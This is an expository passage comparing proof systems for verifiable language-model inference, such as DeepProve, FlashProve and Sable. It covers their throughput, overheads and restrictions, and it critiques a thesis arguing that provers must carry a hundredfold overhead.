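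Better proof systems have so far brought larger gains for language models than special hardware has. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proved complete answers by checking the finished sequence instead of the token-by-token process that generated it. The prover handled 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, which the researchers reported as 20 to 60 times faster than earlier work. Spreading the proof over several machines raised the rate to 1,855 tokens per minute and reduced the memory each machine needed.

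Provers for much larger models followed in the same year. The company Attestable reports 53 tokens per second for the 31-billion-weight Gemma 4. Anthropic's FlashProve proves inference for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses about 17 billion for each token. FlashProve processes about 110 tokens per second on one H100, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). At that rate, 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds. An older prover, VerInf, took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

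The last column below multiplies the weights in use by the tokens per second, which roughly gives the multiplications covered per second:

| Prover | Model | Hardware | Tokens per second | Reported overhead | Multiplications covered per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion weights | A100 | 2.6 | – | 33 billion |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million | CPU server | 2.9 | 24 to about 1,000 | 0.36 billion |
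| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | H100 | 53 | – | 1.6 trillion |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 17 billion in use | H100 | 110 | 72–94 | 1.9 trillion |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | RTX PRO 6000 | 44 | 41–50 | 1.4 trillion |

The three newest systems are about 40 to 60 times as fast as zkLLM by this measure, and newer GPUs can explain only a small part of the difference. Attestable's figure comes from a company blog post. In August, noze noted that the company had not named its proof system or released what others would need to repeat the benchmark, and in November Infobae reported that the code was still unpublished. The rate is believable because two systems with public code come close to it, but nobody can judge whether the proof is secure without a description of it.

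The published overheads have different baselines. Sable's is relative to its developer's own program for running the integer model. FlashProve's is relative to the GPU time of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, running the same model on eight H100s in an 8-bit format. FlashProve's baseline is closer to what a company would run.

The speed also comes with restrictions. According to Infobae, FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens, works only for mixtures of experts, and covers an integer version of the model that picks tokens without randomness. By default, each FlashProve proof checks only the one token that follows the text, according to *Sable*. Sable checks every token of an answer, but its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights. Its integer model chooses the same next token as the original at only 86.3 per cent of positions.

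Sable shows that a prover can avoid the memory limit. For a text of 16,384 tokens, the prover has to commit to about 600 billion field elements, or 2.4 terabytes at 4 bytes each. It works through the model twice, one layer at a time, and recomputes values instead of storing them. It needs one GPU and less than 190 gigabytes of host memory.

None of these systems proves a backward pass. A training prover would have to do that and also commit to the updated weights at every step, though for a frontier run the commitments may add relatively little. FlashProve commits to its 400 billion weights in about 39 minutes. If that is the time on one GPU, it is small compared with the roughly 26 GPU-hours needed to train a dense model of that size for one step on 16 million tokens. Committing to Adam's two moving averages as well would triple the work, and the higher precision of training would increase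 it further, but the total would still be far below a 70-fold overhead.

Number formats are a harder problem, because these provers depend on exact integer arithmetic. OPEN-1B used integers for much of its training, but ran at less than a fifth of normal speed. If someone solved the number-format problem and matched Sable's overhead for a complete training step, proving a $100 million run would cost $4 billion to $5 billion.

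### Is a hundredfold overhead unavoidable?

Guo (2026) argues in the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon* that provers cannot avoid an overhead of 100 to 200 times for non-linear functions such as ReLU. Deciding whether a number is negative takes a number of logic gates proportional to its length in bits. Guo reasons that a very short proof that many ReLUs are correct could be turned into a circuit with fewer gates than the task requires, which is impossible, so the proof must have a minimum length. Guo concludes that each ReLU needs proof data proportional to the bit length of the field, while each multiplication in a linear layer needs a constant amount. For a 128-bit field the ratio is 128, and allowances for the inefficiencies of real protocols raise it to about 147.

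The argument assumes a polynomial-time prover, which is true of every practical system, but its other assumptions matter more. Sable works in a 31-bit field and uses larger numbers only for the random challenges, so the same formula would give 31 instead of 128. Neural network values are also much shorter than 128 bits, and a lookup can check a short value with a few field elements.

The derivation also has a gap. In Guo's lemma, the proof length per ReLU is at least the number of gates divided by the field's bit length. The number of gates is proportional to the bit length, so this lower bound is a constant. The theorem that follows nevertheless gives a bound proportional to the bit length, and the minimum of 128 depends on that extra factor.

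The ratio of 128 compares the amount of proof data for two kinds of operation and does not measure proving time. Even if it is correct, a whole model would not necessarily take 128 times as long to prove as to run. In a layer 4,096 wide, each ReLU follows 4,096 multiplications, so a ReLU that needed 128 times as much proof data as a multiplication would add only 3 per cent to the layer's total. Guo nevertheless applies the ratio to a complete model, in an example where a ten-second computation takes about 22 minutes to prove.

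Xia and colleagues cite a figure from DeepProve's developers that proving a whole model's inference can take as little as 24 times as long as running it. This ratio of running times cannot refute a theorem about proof length, but it contradicts the wider claim that proving inference must take at least 100 times as long as running it. However, 24 is the bottom of a range that extends to about 1,000, and a slow baseline can make any prover look efficient. FlashProve's overhead of 72 to 94 times is stronger evidence because it was measured against a fast serving program.

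The only obvious minimum for prover overhead is much lower, a factor of 1, because the prover has to run the computation once. This assumes that the run counts towards proving time. Thaler's 2013 experiment came within one per cent of this minimum for a single large matrix product, though it used no commitments and was compared against a slow baseline.
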